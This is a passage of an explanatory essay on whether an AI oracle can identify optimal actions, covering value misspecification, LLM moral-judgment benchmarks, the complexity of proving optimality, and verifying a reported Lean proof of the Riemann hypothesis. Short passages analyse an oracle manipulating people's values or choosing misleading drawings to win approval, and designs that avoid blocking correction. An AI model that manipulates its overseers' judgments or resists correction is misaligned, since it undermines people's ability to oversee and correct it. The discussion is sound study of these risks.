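So any V an oracle learns may be slightly wrong, and how much this matters depends on what people ask. Suppose the council's V covers flood damage and cost but leaves out the riverside, where residents walk and swim. The wall scores 70 whether or not the riverside is counted. Burying the river in a concrete pipe scores 95 on V, but −500 with the riverside included.

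If the council asks, "What is best according to V?", the correct answer is the pipe. V is wrong about only one thing, but that is enough to mislead a powerful search. (Such a search may also take more computing power than anyone has, but that is a separate problem.)

The council could ask, "What would we judge best?" This question doesn't use V, so a mistake in V doesn't affect the answer. An oracle that predicts the councillors well will foresee that they would reject the pipe as soon as they saw the drawings. But their judgement depends on what they see. If the oracle looks for whatever they would approve, it might choose the pipe along with drawings that leave out the riverside.

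Christiano recommends rewording the question so that the adviser asks itself, roughly, "Given that my best guess about the user's values is V, what should I do?" V is now a guess about someone else's values, so the adviser should allow for the chance that V is wrong and for the benefit of learning more about those values.

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the residents care about the riverside. The expected value of the pipe is then 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × (−500) = 35.5, far below the wall's 70. The council could also ask the residents first, then build the pipe if they don't care and the wall if they do. Asking would cause a delay, which takes off 2 points, so the expected value of this plan is 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 70 − 2 = 90.5. This is the highest of the three, so the oracle should tell the council to ask.

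This wording copes with a slightly mistaken V only if the oracle gives the possible mistake a high enough probability. If it puts the probability at 1 in 1,000, asking first is worth about 93.0 and the pipe about 94.4, so it recommends the pipe. If none of the value functions it considers includes the riverside, the probability is effectively zero and the question is no better than "What is best according to V?" Christiano also wants the adviser to reject any step that would stop people from correcting it, though he admits he does not know exactly what this requires.

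### How well models predict moral judgments

Researchers can at least test whether a machine can predict what people would judge best. Large language models learn from human writing, which includes many moral opinions. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an early system called Delphi was trained on 1.75 million moral judgments, mostly from educated crowd workers in the United States. More recent studies test general-purpose models.

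On short, clear cases, the best models agree with people about as often as people agree with each other. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) used 500 cases from an existing benchmark, some of which ask whether an excuse for neglecting a duty is reasonable. Three people from a pool of five judged each case. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority in 88.3 to 88.9 per cent of cases, while the annotators agreed with each other 88.1 per cent of the time. These figures are not quite comparable, because it is easier to match a majority than another individual. Five annotators are also a very small sample.

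Models also get closer to people's views on harder trade-offs as they get larger, but only slowly. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, tested 75 model configurations on up to 10,000 dilemmas each, in which a self-driving car cannot avoid a fatal crash. The dilemmas varied nine factors, such as the victims' ages, how many there were and whether they were crossing legally. Takemoto measured how much each factor changed a model's choices, then compared these nine numbers with the results of an online experiment that had collected 40 million human decisions. The distance D from the human results fell with the number of parameters S roughly as

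$$D \propto S^{-0.10}$$

so a model ten times larger is about 21 per cent closer to people. At this rate, halving the distance takes a model about 1,000 times larger. Size accounted for only about half of the variation between models, and the sizes of the commercial models were outside estimates.

Models' verdicts match people's least well where people disagree. For *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) collected 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, along with 51,776 human verdicts, an average of 32 per dilemma. They then asked each model for as many verdicts on each dilemma as people had given. For the best single models, the share of verdicts that called the behaviour acceptable differed from the human share by 25 percentage points on average. On dilemmas that split people almost evenly, the gap was about 34 points,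 because the models often gave nearly the same verdict every time. These are probably the cases in which people most want advice. Some of the gap may come from the method, since the models read rewritten versions of the dilemmas while the people had read the originals.

How closely models match people's moral judgments also depends on wording and culture. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), models' ratings of moral scenarios were almost identical to people's, but the correlation weakened considerably when the researchers reworded the scenarios. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (2025) compared models with two international surveys of moral attitudes, and no model matched the surveys consistently well across all countries.

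A model can also reach the same verdict as people for different reasons. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, described a doctor who either reported fraudulent billing or kept quiet. People and all five models thought better of the doctor's character after a report. Reporting barely changed people's ratings of how much the doctor wanted to help others (−0.01 on a six-point scale), but it raised the models' ratings by 0.65 to 3.52 points. It also made people suspect more strongly that the doctor wanted to harm a colleague (+0.66 points), while the models showed no consistent change. An adviser that misses such suspicions could misjudge how the doctor's colleagues will react.

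Machidon and colleagues found a smaller difference when they asked people and models which moral principles made an action wrong. The overlap between a person's list and a model's was 0.35, where 1 means identical lists. But the overlap between two people's lists was 0.42, so much of this difference also exists between people. The principles a model lists also may not be what produced its verdict.

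A model that perfectly predicted people's moral judgments could still give wrong answers about what is right. These tests define the correct answer as whatever people said, so a model with a perfect score reproduces their mistakes. In a society that accepted slavery, a model could have scored well by labelling it acceptable. An answer that differs from the majority's may be a poor prediction of people's judgments or an improvement on them, but the tests count both as errors. For this reason, Machidon and colleagues treat the majority verdict as a point of comparison and not as the moral truth.

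Still, these results weaken the case against oracles for everyday questions. Models now contain a lot of information about what people call right, even though nobody has fully written it down. The results provide much less evidence about an unrestricted search for the best plan, because that search favours unusual plans. Nobody has compared models' judgments of such plans with people's, and people's first reactions to them may be wrong.

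### Could an oracle help to find the values?

If people's present judgments are not good enough, an oracle could try to predict what they would think after learning more and reflecting longer. Yudkowsky proposed a version of this called coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish to be, to the extent that their wishes would then agree.

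One argument for optimism is that working out what people value is an ordinary scientific problem. Suppose explorers met an intelligent alien species whose values and biases were nothing like ours, and the aliens were happy to be studied. After generations of work by thousands of brilliant people, we would probably understand what the aliens wanted. If so, a machine could in principle work out what humans want.

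Predicting long reflection also helps to separate values from mistakes. A patient who believes that homeopathic pills work better than conventional ones might take the homeopathic pill when she is in a hurry, but the conventional one when she has time to study the evidence. The natural explanation is that she values her health and started with a false belief, so an oracle should recommend the conventional pill even when she has no time to think. This approach avoids Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem by assuming that choices made after long thought reflect people's values better than hasty ones do. This normative assumption is plausible, and much weaker than assuming that people are rational.

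People may not have a fixed set of values for an oracle to find. What they want changes over time and with the options in front of them, and they have conflicting wishes about what to want. Reflection might lead the same person to different conclusions depending on which book she read first. There is also no obvious way to test an oracle's account of someone's values. Its forecasts will fail if its model of the weather is wrong, but it could be wrong about a person's values and still predict everything she does.

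Some values may also be impossible to rank. Suppose that after long thought the councillors find neither the wall nor moving the houses better. If the two were equally good, making the wall £1,000 cheaper would make it the better option, but the councillors might still find neither better. The philosopher Ruth Chang describes such options as "on a par". No scoring system with one number per option can represent this, because if the original scores were equal, the £1,000 saving would make the wall better, and if they were unequal, one option would already have been better. Perhaps the councillors don't know their own values well enough, in which case an oracle could help. If the options really are on a par, both are optimal in the sense that no alternative is better. An oracle could report that and leave the choice to the council, but one that has to rank every plan by a single score would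 choose between them arbitrarily.

Thoughtful people also end up with different moral theories. Suppose one theory scores the wall 10 and moving the houses 6, and another scores them 2 and 3. If the oracle weights the theories equally, the wall averages 6 and moving the houses averages 4.5. Multiplying the second theory's scores by ten keeps their ratio the same, but the averages become 15 for the wall and 18 for moving the houses, so the ranking reverses. Neither theory provides a way to tell which scale is right. The oracle could instead tell the council where the theories disagree, which would be useful even though it would not identify the best action.

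Evolutionary debunking arguments cast doubt on the moral judgments we start from when we reflect. Natural selection favoured moral feelings that helped our ancestors to leave descendants, whether or not those feelings were true. If so, widespread agreement is weak evidence of moral truth, and long reflection might only make the original errors more consistent. Christiano makes a related point: the most likely principled answer to the question of what the human brain is optimising is something like reproductive success, which is not what anyone hopes to learn from an oracle. Debunking arguments are a serious problem for someone who wants an oracle to discover moral truths that do not depend on human attitudes. They matter much less if values just are what people would endorse on reflection, because then there is no separate moral truth for people to be wrong about.

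The oracle's answers could also change the values that people use to judge them. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) showed that a system that learns its values from people can have a motive to manipulate what they teach it, and described an "indifferent" design that avoids this. A system can also influence people without such a motive. *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023) reported an experiment in which ChatGPT argued for or against sacrificing one life to save five, depending on the wording of the question, and its advice influenced readers' judgments. The researchers recruited 1,851 people but analysed only the 767 who could later correctly identify the advice and its source, so the effect on less attentive readers is uncertain.

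It can be hard to say whether such a change is for the worse. Armstrong gives the example of a simple machine that presses one button until an outsider flips a switch, and then presses another. The machine's behaviour is the same whether we interpret the switch as coercive brain surgery on a person, a release from annoying social obligations or a change in what gives the person pleasure. An oracle's advice could work like the switch, and a council that was delighted with the pipe ten years later might have been either persuaded or manipulated.

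One proposed remedy is to give the oracle the goal of making people's beliefs more accurate while leaving their values almost unchanged. The oracle would then have to distinguish beliefs from values, which it can't do from behaviour alone. The remedy could also prevent changes in values that people would welcome. A councillor who learns what the last flood did to the forty households may come to care about them more, and few people would want an oracle to withhold that information for that reason.

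## The view that no bounded reasoner can establish that an action is optimal

Even if the council had a complete and correct account of its residents' values, and so could put a number on any outcome, it might still be unable to tell whether a plan is the best one. Engineers can test whether a plan keeps the high street dry by studying that plan, but the claim that no plan does better is about every possible plan, including those nobody has looked at.

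Checking that a route is the shortest can take far more work than checking its length. Suppose a van has to visit 20 stops and return to the first. The starting point and direction don't affect the length, so there are 19!/2 different routes, or about 6 × 10¹⁶. If an oracle recommends one and says it is 92 km long, a clerk can check the length in a minute by adding up 20 distances. Checking that no route is shorter by measuring them all would take almost two years, even for a computer that measured a billion routes a second.

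Better methods can find the shortest round of 20 stops in moments, so the clerk could use one of those instead. But every known method that always finds the shortest route is too slow to use on some larger rounds. No one knows of a kind of short proof that could always show that the shortest route is the shortest, either.

### Why a short proof is unlikely in general

Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if some method solves it in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Planning a route with 40 stops takes 8 times as long as planning one with 20 if the number of steps grows as the cube of the number of stops, but about a million times as long if it doubles with each extra stop.

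Computer scientists also classify problems by how hard their answers are to check. A certificate is extra information that lets someone confirm an answer with far less work than it took to find. The class NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. "Is there a round shorter than 95 km?" is in NP, because any such round is a certificate. The class coNP contains the yes-or-no questions for which every "no" has a certificate of this kind. "Is this the shortest round?" is in coNP, because a single shorter round proves that the answer is no. It is much less clear what could prove that the answer is yes.

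Papadimitriou and Steiglitz (1977), in *On the Complexity of Local Search for the Traveling Salesman Problem*, proved that deciding whether there is a shorter route than a given one is NP-complete, meaning that it is in NP and at least as hard as every other problem in NP. It follows that deciding whether a given route is optimal is coNP-complete. If every optimal route had a short certificate of its optimality, then every "yes" answer to a problem in coNP would have a short certificate too, and NP and coNP would be the same class. Most computer scientists believe that they are different, but nobody has proved it.

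The proof starts with 20 villages, roads between some pairs of them, and a path along the roads that visits each village once. Deciding whether there is also a round trip that keeps to the roads and visits each village once is NP-complete, even for someone who already has the path. This becomes a delivery problem if the distance between two villages is 1 when a road joins them and 2 when none does. The path uses 19 roads, so its length is 19. If no road joins its two ends, closing it into a loop adds 2, for a total of 21. A round trip by road alone would have length 20, and any other route would have length at least 21. The route of length 21 is therefore the shortest exactly when no round trip by road exists, so anyone who could quickly recognise optimal routes could also quickly decide whether such a round trip exists. *Minimal TSP Tour is coNP-Complete* (De Biasi, 2014) gives another proof,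 which starts from a problem in logic.

A judge might settle for knowing that a route is at most twice as long as the shortest, but in general this is just as hard to check as whether the route is the shortest. If the distance between villages without a road goes up from 2 to 22, the known route has length 19 + 22 = 41, and a round trip by road would still have length 20. To tell whether 41 is at most twice the minimum, the judge again has to find out whether the round trip exists. Unlike the $15,000 set by Simon's house seller, a standard such as "at most twice the best" depends on the best, which nobody knows.

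Papadimitriou and Steiglitz point out an exception. If the direct route between two places is never longer than a route through a third, as with shortest distances by road, fast methods can find a round at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest. The problem with the 22s breaks this rule, because two villages listed as 22 apart may both have roads of length 1 to a third village.

### When the parts of a plan interact

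The length of a route is at least a simple sum. The value of a policy often depends on how its parts work together, and Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, uses a salad bar to show why this makes the search harder. A customer who rates each ingredient separately can take everything that scores above 5, which needs only one look at each. But she may end up with sun-dried tomatoes on pineapple, two ingredients she loves and a combination she finds disgusting. To be sure of the best salad, she has to consider combinations. With 30 ingredients there are 2³⁰ − 1 of them, or just over a billion, and at one a second she would need 34 years. At a billion a second, 50 ingredients would take 13 days and 60 would take about 37 years. (Stenseke gives 37 billion years for 60, but that is the time at one salad a second.)

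Flood measures can interact like this too. A wall keeps the river out but can also trap rainwater, so new drains might be essential if the wall is built and useless otherwise. If the value of each combination has to be worked out separately, any combination the oracle has not examined might be the best. No certificate would let a judge avoid examining every combination, because any that the judge left out might be better. Proving optimality without checking them all requires a rule that connects the value of one combination to the values of others.

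Stenseke finds similar obstacles in three families of moral theory, which focus on consequences, duties and character. Judging actions by their consequences requires comparing plans and estimating causes. Following general rules requires working out what they imply, and some problems in logic are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve every case. Learning good character from examples may require far too many of them. He concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible.

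This conclusion is about machines that always satisfy the ideal exactly. A machine that falls short of it could still give excellent advice, and Stenseke himself describes a trade-off between the best answer and one that is good enough for the resources available. People are limited in the same way, so the results give no reason to prefer a councillor's judgement to an oracle's. But they do give reason to doubt any person or machine that claims to have found the best action in a large, unstructured set.

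### Plans that depend on what happens

A sensible flood policy also changes as evidence comes in. Suppose the council makes one decision a year for five years, with 10 possible actions each time, and between decisions it observes whether the river has flooded. If it had to fix all five actions in advance, it would have 10⁵ = 100,000 plans to choose from. A contingent plan instead gives an action for each sequence of observations. It needs one action for the first year, two for the second (one if there has been a flood and one if not), then four, eight and sixteen. The number of plans is therefore

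$$10^{1+2+4+8+16} = 10^{31}$$

The council can avoid comparing these one by one by working backward from the last year. It finds the best final action for each possible history of actions and floods, then uses those results to find the best action for the year before, and so on. This takes about 1.7 million evaluations, which is easy for a computer. But each extra year multiplies the work by 20, so 20 yearly decisions would take more than 10²⁵ evaluations.

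The council can shorten the calculation if it can observe everything about the present that matters for the future. Suppose the river and its defences are always in one of 100 states, and inspectors can tell which. The past then makes no difference, so the council only needs to compare the 10 actions for each state in each year, which over 20 years means 100 × 10 × 20 = 20,000 cases. Usually, though, inspectors see only signs of the true state, such as damp patches on a bank that may or may not be rotten inside. The right action then depends on what all the signs so far suggest.

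Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that a computer can find an optimal plan in time polynomial in the number of states when the decision-maker can see the state, but that the problem is PSPACE-complete when the state is only partly visible. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all of NP and coNP, so a fast general method is even less likely here than for delivery rounds. Even when the state is fully visible, the problem can be hard in practice, because 30 yes-or-no facts about the river give more than a billion states.

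Partial observation also makes it harder to assess one plan. According to *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies*, calculating the expected value of a plan with a short description is complete for PP, a class between NP and PSPACE. Even a short plan can unfold in an enormous number of ways, so a claim about its value is not always easy to check exactly.

An approximate check is much easier. The council can simulate the plan many times and average the results. If values run from 0 to 1, the average of 10,000 simulations has a standard error of at most 0.005, no matter how many possible futures there are. The main weakness is that simulation can miss rare disasters. If the plan has a 1 in 100,000 chance of destroying the town, there is about a 90 per cent chance that none of the 10,000 simulations will show this happening. Simulation also depends on a good model of the river, and it doesn't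 show whether a plan that nobody has simulated would be better.

### Effects that nobody can foresee

These calculations all assume that the council knows how likely each outcome is. The philosopher James Lenman argued in 2000 that we have almost no idea of the total consequences of what we do. In his example, a bandit in ancient Germany spares a pregnant woman whose distant descendant is Adolf Hitler. A flood wall will also change where people live and whom they meet, and therefore which children are born. Those children's descendants will affect the world for as long as there are people.

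This is a serious problem for anyone who wants the action that is in fact best. Suppose the wall is better than moving the houses by 10 points on the effects the council can foresee, and the difference in long-run effects is normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1,000 points. The chance that the wall is better overall is then only 50.4 per cent.

The philosopher Hilary Greaves argued in 2016 that in simple cases the unforeseeable effects cancel out when we calculate expected value. For every story in which building the wall leads to a future tyrant, there is an equally likely one in which moving the houses does. The expected difference in long-run effects is then zero, so the wall is still 10 points ahead.

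Greaves thought other cases are harder, because there are specific reasons to expect large effects in both directions. The wall might encourage people to settle on the flood plain, where a failure in sixty years would kill many of them. It might also keep the town prosperous enough to build something better by then. The council has no principled way to weigh these possibilities. If reasonable estimates of the long-run difference range from −30 to +40, the wall's overall advantage is between −20 and +50, and the council can't tell which option has the higher expected value.

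An oracle with much more evidence could narrow this range, but it would have to make forecasts that nobody could check for generations. The council could make the problem easier by counting only the next fifty years, but "optimal" would then mean only "best over fifty years". If Greaves's worry is right, it also casts doubt on more modest advice, such as the claim that the wall is better than doing nothing. It doesn't affect the claim that the wall will keep the river out of the high street this winter.

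### Agreeing on many values

It was also generous to assume that the council and the oracle already share a full account of values. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) studies how much communication such agreement requires. In its model, N agents, human or machine, consider M objectives, each of which assigns every possible state of the world a score from 0 to 1. The agents start with different beliefs and exchange messages until, with high probability, their expected scores on every objective differ by no more than a small amount ε. They are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power, so any remaining difficulty comes from the communication itself.

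Nayebi proved that for some objectives and starting beliefs, any method of reaching agreement needs at least on the order of

$$M N^2 \log(1/\varepsilon)$$

bits. He concludes that encoding "all human values" is intractable and that people should agree on a small set of values for AI systems instead.

The formula supports this conclusion less than it might seem to. With one person, one oracle, a thousand values and ε = 0.01, it gives about 27,000 bits, or a page or two of text, if the constant in front is 1. The requirement becomes impossible to meet only if the number of values is astronomical, for instance if there is a separate value for every possible state of the world. A commenter on Nayebi's summary, *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees*, accepted that the bits have to come from somewhere but pointed out that a language model's training text can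 supply about 10¹⁵ of them, and that some bits are much easier to get than others.

A second bound is more worrying, though it applies only to methods of reaching agreement in which the agents first find a common starting point and no message changes their beliefs too sharply. Its main term is MN²Dν, where D is the number of states and ν measures how far apart the agents' beliefs are at the start. With two agents, two values, ν = 0.1 and 30 yes-or-no facts about the world, this term is about 100 megabytes, again taking the constant as 1. With 60 facts, it is about 100 million gigabytes.

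Nayebi also considered agents with limited computing power that learn about each other's beliefs by drawing samples. If two agents' beliefs differ by one part in a million, they may need on the order of a million samples before they can start exchanging messages. For the same reason, 10,000 simulations can miss a rare disaster.

All these bounds are for the worst case, and Nayebi also shows that agents with unlimited computing power can always reach agreement eventually. His framework can cover agreement about which action is optimal as well as about values. But two agents who agree may both be wrong, so even unlimited communication would not prove that their choice was the best. His advice to use few values makes sense for a coding assistant but is less helpful to a council that asks what is best, because a powerful search may sacrifice any value the council drops, like the riverside in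 the earlier example.

### When should the oracle stop looking?

An oracle has limited time and memory too, so unless it can prove that no better plan exists, it can report only the best plan it has found. It may honestly say that the wall is the best of the 40,000 plans it compared, but that doesn't show that the wall is the best possible plan.

Sampling can give the oracle a little information about the plans it has not examined. If it picks 500 delivery routes at random, there is a 99.3 per cent chance that at least one of them is among the shortest 1 per cent of all routes. But that 1 per cent contains about 6 × 10¹⁴ routes, some of which may be much longer than the best. A clever search will usually find a far better route than random sampling does, but this doesn't prove how close that route is to the best.

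The oracle also has to decide when to stop searching. Suppose the van is due to leave, and another ten minutes of searching would shorten the round by 1 km on average, which is worth 50p to the firm. If a ten-minute delay costs £5, the oracle should answer now. But it had to estimate the saving first, which also took time. Working out how long to spend on the estimate would take time too. Russell and Subramanian rejected the ideal of always choosing the best computations for this reason.

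In practice, the designer ends the regress with a rule, such as a fixed time limit or a limit on how long the search can continue without improvement. A good rule makes the oracle more useful on average, but the oracle's plan may not be optimal even if the search stops at the right moment.

### Proofs that cover every plan at once

The best reply to this view is that a proof of optimality doesn't always have to go through the alternatives. Suppose the council can build x sections of wall, which protect 3 houses each, and y sections of embankment, which protect 2 houses each. Its crew has time for 10 sections in total, and there is enough stone for 6 sections of wall. The council wants to maximise 3x + 2y, subject to

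$$x + y \le 10, \qquad x \le 6, \qquad x, y \ge 0$$

An oracle recommends 6 sections of wall and 4 of embankment, which protect 3 × 6 + 2 × 4 = 26 houses. To prove that no plan does better, it only has to add twice the first limit to the second:

$$3x + 2y = 2(x + y) + x \le 2 \times 10 + 6 = 26$$

This covers every plan within the limits, including the infinitely many that use fractions of a section. The certificate is the two multipliers, 2 and 1. A councillor who could never have found the plan can use them to check it with school algebra.

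The council's problem is a linear program, in which the goal and the limits are all weighted sums. Every linear program with an optimal solution also has multipliers that prove the solution optimal, a fact called duality. The multipliers may be hard to find when there are thousands of variables, but checking them still takes only multiplication and addition.

A similar argument can work for delivery rounds, even though they are not linear programs (the van can't take half of one road and half of another). Suppose two villages have three stops each, with stops in the same village 1 km apart and stops in different villages 10 km apart. Any round has 6 legs, and at least 2 of them must go between the villages, since the van has to leave each village and come back. So every round is at least 2 × 10 + 4 × 1 = 24 km long. A van that finishes one village before driving to the other covers exactly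 24 km, which proves that its route is optimal without comparing all 60 possible routes.

In 1954, Dantzig, Fulkerson and Johnson used this approach to find the shortest tour of 49 cities in the United States, and published it with a proof that a person could check by hand. They relaxed the problem by letting the traveller split between roads, which allowed every real tour along with many impossible ones. The best solution to the relaxed problem can't be longer than the shortest real tour, so its length is a lower bound. They then added rules that all real tours obey, like the rule about leaving each village, which excluded impossible solutions and raised the bound until it equalled the length of their tour.

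Applegate, Bixby and colleagues (2009), in *Certification of an optimal TSP tour through 85,900 cities*, did the same for a much larger problem. (TSP stands for "travelling salesman problem", the problem of finding the shortest round trip.) Their tour was 142,382,641 long, and 18,312 rules gave a lower bound of about 142,381,678, which left a gap of 963. A round trip crosses the boundary of any group of cities an even number of times, so it crosses either exactly twice or at least four times. To close the gap, they repeatedly divided the tours into cases this way until each case had a lower bound above 142,382,640. All the distances are whole numbers, so no tour can be shorter than theirs.

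Finding the solution and the proof took more than 136 years of processor time. The certificate is a 32-megabyte file, and a program of 6,646 lines can check it in about 569 hours on one processor, roughly a two-thousandth of the processor time. That is still too much work to do by hand, but a person can read the checking program, which is far simpler than the software that found the tour, and let a computer run it. The program spent almost all of the 569 hours on 826 rules that matched no known type, each of which it had to verify by solving a smaller routing problem.

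The record for a shortest-possible tour on real roads is 81,998 stops, according to the University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea*. The computation finished in March 2025. The team quotes a newspaper's claim that a laptop would need 1,000 years to find the best route between 22 cities, and replies that this is true only if the laptop checks every route in turn. The number of possible routes between the Korean bars is roughly a 2 followed by 367,308 zeros.

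Based on walking times estimated by mapping software, the tour takes 178 days, and no other order of stops would save even a second. Some of the 90,680 bars on the original list shared coordinates, perhaps because they were on different floors of one building. The team kept only one bar from each such group because it had no easy way to measure time spent on stairs or in lifts. The certificate proves that the tour is optimal for this model, but a walker still has to decide whether the model is good enough.

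### Proofs that a plan is close to the best

A lower bound on cost is useful even if it never reaches the cost of the best known plan, because it limits how much better any other plan could be. If a plan costs U and no plan can cost less than L, then that plan costs at most U − L more than the best possible plan.

For a tour of the 250,000 stars in the University of Waterloo's *250,000 Stars*, the gap between the tour's length and the lower bound is 4.2 parsecs out of 979,419, or about 0.0004 per cent. Nobody has proved that the tour is the shortest, but the difference is too small to matter to anyone planning a trip. The gap for another tour, of 1.33 billion stars, is larger but still only 0.38 per cent, so the lower bound shows that this tour is nearly optimal too. A judge who relied on a rough comparison with the average distance between stars would have rejected it as far too long. NASA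 estimates that distance at a little over four light-years in our galaxy, and the tour's average leg was about three times that.

A crude bound may be enough if the measure of value has a natural limit. In Jill's case, a complete cure is worth 100 and nothing can be better. If she has strong evidence that drug B is the cure, she doesn't have to check the other 24,000 drugs on Feldman's list. Without that evidence, drug A is still worth 80, so she knows no drug could beat it by more than 20.

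The council can sometimes use the same method. Suppose it wants to minimise the cost of its flood scheme plus the expected damage, and an oracle finds a scheme that costs £200,000 and leaves £100,000 of expected damage. Neither cost nor damage can be less than zero, so no other scheme could save more than a further £300,000. This limit applies even to schemes that nobody has thought of. But it no longer holds if the council also counts benefits, because another scheme might include a riverside park worth millions to the residents.

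### Which decisions have this structure?

Planners can often prove that a solution is optimal, or close to it, when they schedule airline crews, run power stations or route vans. In these problems they can describe every allowed plan in advance, express its value as a formula and write the limits as equations or inequalities. Parts of the council's problem are similar. If the council has a fixed budget and a list of houses, and protecting one does not affect the others, an oracle could choose which to protect and supply a certificate.

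The question "What is the best thing to do about the river?" is different because there is no complete description of the possible plans, so there is nothing to relax. A proof that the wall is the best of all schemes for the riverbank doesn't show that the wall is better than paying farmers upstream to let their fields flood. The council could add that option and ask again, but it would never know whether it had left out another one. And if the council's values have no natural limit, or only a very high one, a crude bound won't help it choose a plan, even though the bound is true. For example, the council might learn only that the wall scores 70 and that nothing can score more than 10,000.

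If the standard conjectures are true, the hardness results rule out a method that is fast on every problem. They don't prove that any particular decision is hard, and the problems people actually face may be much easier. The Korean tour is an example. But success with tours doesn't show that other decisions are easy, and size is a poor guide to difficulty. When Applegate and colleagues were preparing their certificate, they had to solve small routing problems to check rules, and five of these each took more than 100 hours.

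The view is right about an open-ended search for the best action, but it doesn't hold for every decision. An oracle that says a plan is optimal should be able to say which alternatives it has ruled out and how. If it can't, the council could instead ask it to improve on the council's current plan. If a proof is too long for the council to read, the council might still be able to check it through an interactive proof, in which a weaker judge tests a stronger adviser with questions the adviser can't predict.

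## The view that a weaker judge can check a stronger adviser

Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some work, but if someone suggests 83 and 97, a child with a pencil can confirm the answer. Paul Christiano thinks a lot of intellectual work is like this. In a 2022 reply to Yudkowsky, he argued that judging research is usually much easier than producing it, including research on AI safety. If he is right, the town council may not need an oracle it trusts, because it only has to recognise a good answer.

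The claim can't hold for every question, since confirming that a delivery route is the shortest can be as hard as finding it. It also requires the adviser and the judge to agree on what would make an answer right. The adviser has to supply something to inspect besides the answer, and the judge has to be able to assess each piece without being fooled. Mathematics meets these conditions better than any other subject and provides the clearest case so far.

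### A proof that no person has read

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is about the zeta function. For numbers s above 1, this is the sum

$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \frac{1}{4^s} + \cdots$$

and mathematicians extend it to every complex number except 1. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that all its other zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2, which would tell mathematicians a great deal about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Computers had located trillions of zeros without finding an exception. As with the claim that no plan is better than the wall, though, no number of examples could settle the matter.

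On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, the company's AI model. Instead of a normal paper, he published a four-page note and a body of code in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical argument. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) gives the code's size as 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. Reading it at one line a second, without stopping, would take 201 days.

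The work had taken about six weeks. Alpöge wrote that he chose the general direction and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. He also wrote that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his description of them "might make zero sense", as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reported. A reader in 2025 would have had good reason to ignore a proof introduced this way.

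Yet specialists accepted it in only a day. On 21 November the maintainers of Lean and Mathlib, its shared library of definitions and theorems, published a joint statement expressing "full confidence" that the proof was correct (Lean and Mathlib communities, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a long proof of Kepler's conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. Twelve human referees studied it for four years and could say only that they were 99 per cent sure it was correct, according to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática*. Hales then set out to have a computer check the proof, which took until 2014. Most of that time went into translating the argument into a form a computer could check, and Alpöge and Claude delivered their proof already in that form.

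The mathematician Daniel Litt called the Riemann proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" but said that no human understands it yet, according to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*. By December 2026, no journal had published a complete account that people could read.

The Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to award its million-dollar prize for a solution. Its president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that the rules "were drawn up in a pre-AI era", according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Those rules require publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians (Techno-Science, 2026). The institute's caution therefore doesn't mean that anyone has found a mistake.

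### What made the proof checkable

A computer can confirm that code proves a statement without anyone knowing whether it is the right statement. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gave an example eight days before Alpöge's announcement, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Buzzard wrote what looks like this theorem in two lines of Lean, but Lean's natural numbers include 0, so his version is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

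Buzzard suggested testing any claim that Lean has confirmed a theorem by asking whether the formal statement matches the theorem, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that exact statement, and whether the proof exploits a flaw in Lean.

The first test was unusually easy for the Riemann hypothesis. Mathlib already had a definition, which in ordinary notation is

$$\forall s \in \mathbb{C}:\quad \zeta(s) = 0,\ \ s \notin \{-2, -4, -6, \dots\},\ \ s \neq 1 \ \implies\ \operatorname{Re}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

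*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described this work more than a year before the proof existed, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have tailored the statement to their argument. Experts in number theory had also examined the statement. Volunteers then put it in a separate file, and two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement.

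Lean's design handles most of the remaining checking. Much of the software helps people and AI systems write proofs, and nobody has to trust that part. A much smaller program, called the kernel, checks each step of the finished proof against a fixed set of logical rules, regardless of who wrote the proof or why. If Claude had made a mistake anywhere in the 17 million lines, the kernel should have rejected that step.

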